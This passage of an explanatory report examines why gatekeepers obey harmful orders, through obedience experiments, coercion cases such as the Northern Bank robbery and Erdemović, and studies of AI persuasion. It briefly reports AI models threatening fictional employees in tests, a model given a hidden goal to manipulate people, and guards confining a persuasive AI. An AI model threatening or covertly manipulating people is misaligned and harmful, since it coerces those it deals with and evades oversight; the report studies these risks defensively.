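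Caspar's book *Just Following Orders* (2024) combines such experiments with interviews with people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and concludes that perpetrators who say they were just following orders deserve to be believed. Lawfare's review of the book, *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, points out that Caspar asked agents how responsible they felt, but not how responsible they held the experimenter. Milgram's theory is that people who obey shift responsibility to the person giving the orders, but agents feeling less responsible does not show that they held the experimenter more responsible. The reviewer also suspects that some volunteers obeyed to help a young researcher get her results, or found shocks easier to give because they had received some or soon would.

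Many gatekeepers neither decide on an action nor carry it out, but pass an order down the line. In a study of orders to give shocks, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) found no difference in sense of agency between volunteers who relayed the experimenter's orders and volunteers who freely chose what to order. If being under orders is what weakens agency, those relaying orders should have felt less of it. Brain activity linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in an earlier group who had given the shocks themselves. Only 23 people provided usable scans, but the result suggests that distance from the act may weaken a gatekeeper's reaction even when the decision is their own.

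The strongest evidence against the agentic state comes from experiments with beetles. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, asked people to drop seven live beetles one by one into a coffee grinder and switch it on. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. The experimenter instructed one group to do it and reminded the other that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people went ahead when instructed, but only 7 of 22 did when reminded of their choice. In the second, 22 of 31 went ahead when instructed and 11 of 30 when reminded.

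In the second experiment by Götz and colleagues, participants who completed the task reported feeling more responsible for the live beetles than for coffee beans or dead beetles, and many gave the highest possible rating. Participants who were instructed to do it felt no less responsible than those told the choice was theirs, even though the experimenter told anyone who objected, "I am responsible."

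This does not contradict Caspar's finding that people feel less responsible under orders than when they choose freely, because they can feel less responsible and still feel very responsible. But it is then hard to maintain that they obey because they have stopped feeling responsible. Milgram could reply that the feeling goes away during the act and returns by the time researchers ask about it. He could also say that killing a beetle is too minor to need an excuse. But participants reported more tension and less pleasure after grinding live beetles than after grinding anything else, which suggests that the killing did not seem minor to them.

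### Sharing the experimenter's cause

Followership explains well why participants went much further in some versions of Milgram's experiment than in others, which a fixed tendency to obey cannot explain. Haslam and Reicher suggest that participants shift some of their loyalty away from the scientist when the learner is nearby or a friend, and that they can't tell what science requires when two experimenters disagree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* describes a study in which Haslam, Reicher and their colleague Joanne Smith asked psychologists and first-year psychology students to judge how far each version would make participants identify with the experimenter. The more identification the judges expected in a version, the further Milgram's participants had gone in it. However, the judges were guessing what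 participants felt, and the psychologists among them may have known how the versions turned out.

Experiments that vary the cause participants think they are serving provide more direct evidence. In one series, volunteers did a task modelled on Milgram's. Some heard that it would advance neuroscience, and others that it would advance social science. PsyPost's *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings* reports that more people finished the task in the neuroscience group, presumably because neuroscience seemed more like real science. The effect was clear among postgraduates but slight among 396 members of the public.

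Caspar's six versions also showed that people refuse less often when given a purpose, even a dull one. In three versions, volunteers were told that the task checked muscle activity during key presses. They refused 20 per cent of the orders to give a shock, compared with 43 per cent among those given no reason. However, paying volunteers five cents a shock lowered refusal nearly as much, and people can want money without identifying with a cause.

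Asked to explain in their own words, 31 of the 70 volunteers who had never deliberately disobeyed said they had obeyed for the sake of the science, and 31 said that one ought to follow orders or respect authority. Some gave both reasons, and 17 said the pain was bearable. Followership fits many of them, but a belief in following orders was just as common. Götz and colleagues note that in the interviews Milgram's team recorded after the sessions, only a few obedient participants said they obeyed because they identified with science.

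If the followership explanation is right, people who identify more with the person giving the orders should refuse less. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026) tested this on 70 people in Ghent. The experimenter was a South-East Asian woman, and the volunteers came from many countries, so that some would probably feel closer to her than others. Le and Caspar split the volunteers into high- and low-identification groups by their answers to items such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter".

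People in the low group felt more agency when they refused an order to shock than when they obeyed one, while people in the high group showed no such difference. People who identify with an authority may experience its orders as their own wishes, as followership would predict, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they refused.

Caspar's earlier work had also found no link between identification and refusal, except for a simple correlation among the Rwandans that disappeared once the analysis accounted for other influences such as deference to authority. These results count against the theory, but less than they seem to, because Le and Caspar chose a sample size suited to detecting a very large difference and could easily have missed a modest one. Another limitation is that their questionnaire asked about ties to the experimenter, while the theory is mainly about identification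 with the cause, and a volunteer can find a researcher cold and still want the research to succeed.

### Unable to find a way out

If Milgram's participants obeyed for the sake of science, they should have tried to carry out the experiment properly. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked this against 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the baseline. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and then read out the correct answer.

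None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure correctly from start to finish. They always pressed the switch, but in 48.4 per cent of their sequences they skipped or spoiled at least one of the other steps. Participants who later quit did so in 30.6 per cent of their sequences while they were still giving shocks, and several of them followed the procedure perfectly until they refused. The most common mistake among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner could not have heard it, so a wrong answer and another shock were almost certain.

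The experimenter rarely corrected the mistakes or paused the session. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study had collapsed, leaving only the violence. They suggest that the experimenter's silence was a form of control, because participants could no longer rely on the stated rules but knew that he still expected shocks. He made no threat, so this is not coercion in the sense used in this report.

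The tapes fit badly with the picture of volunteers eagerly serving science, and with Milgram's own description of obedient people as absorbed in the technical details of the task. But they record only what people said and did. Petrova notes that participants may have broken the rules out of anxiety or forgetfulness, or deliberately, to cope. Someone who believed in the research might also have rushed through the steps to get an awful duty over with.

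Comparing those who finished with those who quit also has a weakness. Rule-breaking was rare early on, rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, and stayed high after he fell silent. People who quit missed some or all of those later stages, which alone would lower their average rate of rule-breaking. Comparing the two groups at the same voltage would better show whether they behaved differently.

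The videos of the first beetle experiment are better evidence that people feel trapped. Götz and colleagues thought most participants who obeyed looked obliged to follow the experimenter, rather than persuaded by the study's aim. Very few hesitant participants continued when told that the research needed them to. The researchers suggest that people who agree to do something together come to share expectations, and that participants find it hard to disappoint the person leading the task. This would explain how someone can dislike an order, feel fully responsible for carrying it out and still obey. However, this is an interpretation, because the researchers did not measure the sense of obligation.

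### Choosing and training gatekeepers

If the agentic state is the main danger, training should make gatekeepers feel responsible for pressing the button. They could learn in detail what it would do and to whom, and sign for each decision by name. Recruiters would look for people who defer less to authority. Studies by Caspar and by Le and Caspar found that such people refused more often. But none of these experiments included a harmful order that participants ought to have carried out, so they cannot show how often such people would also refuse a valid one. The beetle results also suggest that feeling responsible may not be enough, because people there felt responsible and obeyed anyway.

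If people obey harmful orders because they believe in the leader's project, enthusiasm for that project is a reason for caution. A recruiter would prefer an operator who cares about the people in the valley to one who admires the director. Training that builds pride in the organisation could make operators more likely to obey if the director can present the flood as part of its mission. That pride might also help them refuse if they learn early which orders would betray the mission, since people who believe in a cause have a reason to refuse a leader who abandons it.

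People who feel trapped need practice at getting out more than they need better values or a stronger sense of responsibility. A trainer could have operators practice saying no, giving no further reasons and hanging up while someone plays a director who keeps asking. The director should be patient and polite. According to Kaposi, Milgram's participants quit as soon as they thought the experimenter was being rude, so drills with a shouting officer would prepare people for the easier case.

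All three explanations suggest that it would help to tell gatekeepers plainly that they may refuse. The reminder returns the decision to them, tells a loyal follower that the cause can survive a refusal, and gives a trapped person a way out. Such a reminder had a large effect in the beetle experiments, but this does not help to decide between the explanations, since all three predict that it would work. The person who wanted the beetles killed gave that reminder while making the request. A leader who wants the button pressed wrongfully is unlikely to do the same, so a gatekeeper would have to rely on permission that someone else gave earlier, perhaps years before.

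## Coercion: acting under threat

Permission to refuse does little to help a gatekeeper who expects to suffer for refusing. Nobody threatened the participants in the obedience experiments. A coerced gatekeeper may see that the order is wrong, want to refuse and know how to, but still have a strong reason to press the button.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick proposed a set of conditions that together define coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in simplified form. Applied to the dam, a stranger coerces the operator into opening the sluices if and only if:

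- the stranger aims to keep the operator from refusing
- the stranger communicates a claim to the operator
- the claim is that, if the operator refuses, the stranger will do something that makes refusing less attractive than opening the sluices
- the operator finds the claim credible
- the operator opens the sluices
- part of the operator's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

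On this definition a bluff can coerce, because the operator only has to believe that the stranger is holding a hostage. The threat must also be part of why the operator acts, so an operator who hears it but opens the sluices only because they want the flood has not been coerced. This condition matters when people who have done terrible things later explain their actions by saying that someone had threatened them.

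Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

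The two baselines differ in the opposite direction when someone threatens to withdraw a benefit they never owed. In Nozick's example, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict says one day that he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but the addict was expecting them and prefers that baseline, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat to withhold them. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

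Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected that a shopkeeper who raises prices also leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a worse offer. He compared the proposal with what would have happened if the person making it had not been involved. He thought withholding a benefit becomes a threat when the other person needs it to avoid serious harm, cannot readily get it elsewhere, and faces an improper demand in return.

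Suppose the director of the dam has for years paid for the operator's daughter's medical treatment out of kindness, and now says the payments will stop unless the operator opens the sluices. For Nozick this is a threat. Frankfurt would agree if nobody else would pay and the daughter would become seriously ill, since flooding a valley is plainly an improper thing to ask in return. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on the subject, asked whether the proposal would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. The director is free to stop paying, so on this test there may be no threat. Maximilian Kiener notes that some philosophers who share Wertheimer's moral approach would still call it coercion because the director, like a blackmailer, ties an otherwise permissible act to a demand that should have nothing to do with it.

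The expected baseline is the most useful for predicting whether a gatekeeper will give way, because an operator who stands to lose the treatment will feel much the same pressure whether or not anyone owed it. Judging the operator afterwards is different, because Wertheimer also required that the person have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers does not meet that standard if the demand is to kill, so a gatekeeper can press the button because of a threat and still deserve blame.

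### The Northern Bank robbery

On 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two employees of the Northern Bank, whose headquarters in central Belfast held cash for its branches and cash machines. One of them, Chris Ward, described what followed in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*. The gang kept Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend at home and drove Ward to the house of the other employee, Kevin McMullan, whose wife they took away. They told Ward that he and his family would be dead if he did not cooperate.

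The two men went to work at midday on Monday, carrying mobile phones the gang had given them, and acted as if nothing was wrong. Ward walked out with more than £1 million in a bag as a trial run. He and McMullan then carried boxes of cash to the robbers' van. By Ward's account, no robber entered the bank. The gang got away with about £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible. Sinn Féin, the political party linked to the IRA, said the IRA had denied it.

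The bank had given staff a confidential helpline for such emergencies, but Ward said he could not use it because his family would have been killed. The bank had also divided control of the vault. John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, told the Associated Press that the gang probably chose two officials because the vault had two sets of combinations and no one person knew both. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* also describes the two men as the key-holders.

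A second key-holder is good protection against one dishonest or gullible employee. If each of two people would wrongly open the vault one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would do so only one time in a hundred. But a threat to kill someone's family would make most people comply. If each complies nine times in ten, both comply 81 times in a hundred, even if they decide separately. In Belfast the two key-holders could not really decide separately, because a man who raised the alarm would have endangered his colleague's family as well as his own, so the second key may even have made it harder to refuse.

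It did mean that the robbery took more people. O'Connor thought the gang needed more than a dozen members, including at least four to guard each family. That would rule out a lone criminal, but not a paramilitary organisation. In 1990 the IRA had used hostages to force men to drive car bombs to three military installations, and seven people died.

Prosecutors later charged Ward with being the gang's inside man, claiming he had changed the staff rota so that he would be on duty that day. The case collapsed in 2008 when it emerged that other people could also have known who held the keys, according to The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*, and the judge found Ward not guilty. What Ward did under coercion had looked enough like willing participation for the case to reach court.

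### People who cannot comply

Anyone who can send a believable message can try coercion. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI models threatened fictional employees. One response is to train gatekeepers to be brave, and another is to make sure they can't grant a coercer's demands.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that being unable to comply can protect a person from threats. His examples in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) include time locks on bank vaults and lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling applies the same reasoning to the secret ballot. Voters cannot prove how they voted, so anyone trying to intimidate them cannot tell whom to punish.

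This works only if the coercer knows about it beforehand, so the sign on the lorry is as important as the lock. Schelling stresses that being out of town when a threat arrives does no good if the sender is already committed to it. If the Belfast gang had discovered an unbreakable lock only after seizing the families, they might have refused to believe in it, and the results for the hostages would have been terrible.

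A time lock also has to delay coercers for longer than they are willing to wait. The Belfast gang seized the families on Sunday and emptied the vault at about six on Monday evening, so a lock that opened each morning would not have stopped them. A delay that began only when someone asked to open the vault, and that alerted people elsewhere, would have been more useful, because the gang would have had to hold two families while others looked into the request.

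Limiting what each person can release reduces the reward for threatening them. Keeping attackers from knowing whom to threaten also helps. Schelling notes that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats and makes them harder to bribe. Suppose ten bank employees could serve as key-holders, and the bank picked two at random only after all ten had arrived for work. A gang that had seized the families of two employees overnight would have a 1-in-45 chance that the bank picked those two.

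These arrangements can move the danger elsewhere. If a manager can override the time lock, the gang will go to the manager's house. The arrangements also cause wrongful refusals. A dam operator who cannot open the sluices for twelve hours is a poor target for a kidnapper, but also cannot open them when a flood threatens to burst the dam. Secret voting by a panel of gatekeepers would stop a coercer from singling out those who refused, but someone holding all their families could still threaten to kill every hostage unless the panel voted as instructed.

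### How often was it really coercion?

People who have taken part in mass killings often say they would have been killed if they had refused. One way to check this claim is to look for cases where somebody removed the threat.

The historian Christopher Browning described such an occasion in *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told nearly 500 men to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. Trapp then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out less openly once the shooting started, but Browning estimated that at least 80 per cent of those called on to shoot continued until they had killed 1,500 people.

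Fear of punishment cannot explain why so few of the older men accepted an offer their commander had made in public. The younger men may have doubted that it covered them, and everyone had to decide within moments. Browning attributed much of the men's compliance to conformity, since a man who stepped out left an awful job to his comrades and risked looking weak. Losing their respect would have mattered, but nobody was using it as a threat, so this was not coercion in the sense used here.

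Germans elsewhere received no such offer, and many believed that refusing meant death or a concentration camp. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, searched the records of German war crimes investigations for people who had refused to kill civilians or prisoners of war. He found 85 cases and no proof that anyone had died for refusing. In 49 of them, the person suffered no bad consequences. Others received reprimands, transfers or demotions, and three went to combat units as punishment. An earlier study of 103 cases by Herbert Jäger, which overlaps with Kitterman's, reached similar results. Kitterman later raised his count to 135, still without a death, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

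Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant and lawyer who refused an order in November 1941 to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners, received the worst punishment. He spent the rest of the war detained, mostly in Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay. The main charge was that he had undermined his men's fighting spirit, because he had told them that they too could refuse illegal orders. The authorities seem to have been much more willing to tolerate a man who quietly stayed out of the killing than one who encouraged others to stay out of it.

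Survivors are more likely than the dead to appear in such records, so a few executions could have escaped notice. But defendants in the post-war trials had a strong motive to find an example of someone shot for refusing, and none of the cases that Kitterman or Jäger examined proved to be one. A more serious problem is that a collection of refusals leaves out everyone who gave in to threats and shot. This makes Kitterman's conclusion that the regime's coercive powers were ineffective in every documented case of refusal nearly true by definition. Mild punishments also do not show that the killers were unafraid, because their fear depended on what they believed at the time. Some threats were real. In one of Kitterman's cases, a drunken officer drew his pistol on two men who refused to shoot twenty women and children, and they raised their loaded rifles in response.

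Differences in how people respond to the same order can also help show whether they were coerced. In October 1941 a German battalion commander ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. According to *Ordinary Soldiers*, from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, one complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to organise the shootings and withdrew to his office. If one officer could refuse, the others probably had more room to do so than a claim of coercion would suggest.

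Coercion seems to have played a larger part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and identified fear, and intimidation of Hutus by other Hutus, as the main drivers of the violence. Rwanda's effective state and dense population left people few places to hide from a recruiting party. Unlike German policemen, who could ask for a transfer, Rwandan farmers had to go on living among the neighbours who were demanding that they join in.

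Prisoners have a motive to say they were forced, so their answers may overstate the role of threats. Not all perpetrators give that excuse, though. Many of those Caspar interviewed pointed to their orders, and coercion and fear for their own lives were among several other influences. *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, also lists coercion alongside opportunism, conformity, habit and racism. This research gives no reliable figure for the share of killers who would have refused if nobody had threatened them. In Józefów that share was evidently small. It may have been much larger in Rwanda, but researchers cannot tell because no commander there made an offer like Trapp's.

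### Duress as a defence

Someone who commits a crime because of a serious threat may plead duress. The best-known international ruling on whether duress can excuse killing innocent people concerns Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit received orders to shoot busloads of captured Muslim men and boys at a farm. He told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had objected, and that his superiors had told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He then killed about 70 people, by his own estimate.

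In the ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997), the appeal judges held by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. In the *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997), two of the majority found no consistent rule in the world's legal systems and decided the question largely on policy. They wanted the law to protect innocent people, and thought it fair to expect more courage from soldiers than from civilians, since soldiers accept the risk of violent death. In their view, duress could reduce such a soldier's sentence but not remove his guilt.

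*Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) argues that the law should not demand martyrdom. Cassese would have allowed the defence only if the threat was immediate and grave, the accused had no other way to escape it and had not got into the situation voluntarily, and the crime was not out of proportion to the threat. Someone who kills an innocent person to save their own life will rarely meet the last condition, but Cassese believed it could be met if the victims would have died whatever the accused did. If Erdemović had refused, others would have shot the prisoners and probably him too.

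That exception would seldom cover a gatekeeper. If only the dam operator can open the sluices, refusing saves the valley, so even Cassese's test would probably not excuse an operator who flooded it to save their own life. The exception might cover one member of a large firing squad, whose refusal would not save the victims.

Denying the defence probably does little to make people refuse, because a prison sentence years away is a weak deterrent to someone who expects to be shot within a minute. The majority's rule is more about what soldiers owe to innocent people than about what will stop them from firing. Erdemović did not receive a long sentence even without the defence. The appeal judges let him plead again because he had not understood his first plea, and the tribunal then reduced his sentence from ten years to five.

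Erdemović also told the tribunal that later on the day of the shootings, an officer ordered his unit to kill about 500 more men in a nearby public building. This time he refused, some of his comrades backed him, and nobody shot them for refusing. Men from another unit did the killing instead.

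## How far conversation with an AI moves people to act

Persuasion, unlike a threat, can change a gatekeeper's mind about the action itself. Researchers have tested how well AI systems persuade people in tens of thousands of typed conversations, but they have more often asked people afterwards what they believed than observed what they did.

Whether people believe an AI's claim doesn't settle whether they will act on it, so an AI that is good at changing beliefs is not necessarily good at getting people to press the button. An AI might convince a dam operator that the reservoir is dangerously full, and the operator might still leave the sluices shut because the rules require a second reading. Another operator might doubt the figures but open the sluices anyway to be safe.

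### Changing what people believe

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

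Each rating was the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate the persuasive effect, the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Suppose people who start at 40 end at 42 after the neutral chat and at 55 after talking to the persuader. The effect is 13 points, because 2 points of the 15-point rise would have happened anyway. The researchers made this comparison across the whole sample using a statistical model that adjusts for each person's first rating, the policy and the number of conversations the person had already had. The model also accounts for differences in how persuasive the persuaders were and how easily participants changed their ratings.

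The AI systems had an effect of about 13 points. All the human groups did worse:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader reliably beat the AI average.

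An average shift of 13 points would move someone from 45 to 58, from mild opposition to mild support, but would leave someone who started at 10 firmly opposed. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. About half of the opponents were therefore not persuaded to support it within 14 minutes.

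When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Some changes may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats shifted the moral judgements of 53 people, and that the shifts were larger two weeks later, though they did not extend to punishment. For many gatekeepers it makes little difference how long the change lasts, because an operator who floods a valley cannot undo it after a change of mind.

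### Speed and volume

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much and how quickly it can write. Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

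Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The researchers think volume matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims had larger effects. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied.

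The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. By the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. The restriction also changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The result is still useful to gatekeepers, because a simple limit on messages closed the gap between the AI and the debaters, which eight hours of coaching had not done. But even the limited AI was as persuasive as very good human debaters, who could shift opinions by almost 10 points.

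### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with nearly 15,000 British adults. The main outcome was whether people signed a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work or the treatment of pigs. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Talking to an AI that was trying to get them to sign raised the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

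The researchers also asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most won the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst for getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to agree to a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and an AI that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

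Belief and action may still be linked. The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so a person whose mind changed may have been more likely to sign. With only 15 and eight versions to compare, the researchers could also have missed a fairly strong relationship. But the results do show that an AI's effect on opinions is a poor guide to how many people it will move to act. An evaluator who tested only opinions might pass a system that is unremarkable at changing minds but very good at getting people to sign.

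An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the difference. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. Supporters' attitudes had little room to improve, but many of them needed only some encouragement to sign. A gatekeeper who is already half inclined to press the button is in a similar position. If the dam operator has worried about the water level all evening, an AI may only have to ask what the operator is waiting for, without winning an argument about the danger. An opponent who can choose which operator to approach would look for one who is already inclined to act.

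In the fourth experiment of their comparison between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured action. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p.

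Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and that figure is more relevant to a gatekeeper, who either presses the button or refuses. The canvassers also had to type, though their usual work is talking to people.

### From petitions to gates

Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus is a small, legal and harmless act, and no participant had a duty to refuse or had resolved to. A dam operator who opens the sluices could kill people and go to prison, and has normally promised not to open them without good reason. The petition results therefore can't be used to estimate how many gatekeepers would give in. They may exaggerate the danger, because participants had little reason to refuse. They may also understate it, because the AI did not choose the participants and the conversations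 were short, while a real attempt might go on for weeks.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. Researchers therefore cannot raise the stakes to those a real gatekeeper faces, and the available evidence on costly acts involves only small sums of money. That evidence is mixed.

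An AI persuaded some people to give wrong answers in a quiz that paid them for correct ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. When the AI argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent when a human with a financial incentive argued for it. Some people would have answered wrongly anyway, so these figures overstate how many the persuaders misled. The AI's influence weakened over the ten questions, although people do not always stop trusting an adviser that is often wrong.

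Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side. People who talked to the model were more likely to stake a small bonus on their investment plan. But they were not reliably more likely to give up money for a political cause or a health supplement, even though the model had changed beliefs in both areas. When told to use tactics such as guilt and fear, the model used them much more often, but this did not reliably change what people did.

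Others have also found that a convincing AI may have little effect on action. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), conversations with an AI increased belief in conspiracy theories but had little effect on the mock social media posts that people then wrote. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people chose how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They rated an AI adviser as much more convincing than a human one, yet average donations were similar whether they had consulted the AI, a person or nobody. This shows that people can find an adviser convincing without changing their decision. We can infer little from it about an AI that is trying to get a particular answer, because this one was instructed to advise, not to persuade,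 and mostly endorsed what people already wanted to do.

Longer contact may make people more compliant, though the evidence is thin. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human, a difference of about six people. Some of the gap might be because the partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons. The participants trusted the AI more, and several described it as a good listener. An opponent with a week of access to a gatekeeper might build trust before making the request.

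Doctors are everyday gatekeepers, since patients need their agreement to get many drugs. In *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, the researchers offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about medicines but recommended tests freely. Only 17 per cent of those patients used it, but the share of visits ending in a prescription still fell by 4.6 points, from 87 per cent, and the share including a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

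The chatbot never communicated with the doctors, so it influenced their decisions only through what patients said and asked for. Chen and colleagues found these effects mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, and hardly at all among those who stressed their own authority. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. If openness is the reason, hospitals could remove this influence by appointing stricter doctors, but a doctor who ignores patients will also miss good reasons to change a decision.

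### When people know the AI wants something

A guard whose job is to keep an AI confined knows that its arguments may serve a purpose. Most participants in the persuasion experiments did not know this, and knowing it makes a considerable difference to how far people's beliefs shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated changed nothing, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. But when the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it would hide its aim, the average shift in attitude fell from about 13 points to 6.3.

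A general warning can work about as well as a specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can instruct AI systems to persuade, and that such systems may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent. Telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable further benefit. A gatekeeper may therefore not need to know an AI's exact goal to be more careful.

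But a warning had much less effect when people had to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent picked one, compared with 61.2 per cent when an AI promoted those books. When the researchers warned people about the AI's promotion and labelled the books as sponsored, 55.5 per cent still picked one. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance, and the data rule out anything close to the halving that the political experiments found.

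The difference may come from how much people had to lose. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side of a political question has a reason to distrust its arguments. A reader who knows that a book is sponsored may see no reason to turn it down, since it can still be a good book. A gatekeeper facing a harmful request has much more reason to resist than the readers did, but a clever persuader would try to make pressing the button feel like choosing a book, a small decision with little reason to refuse.

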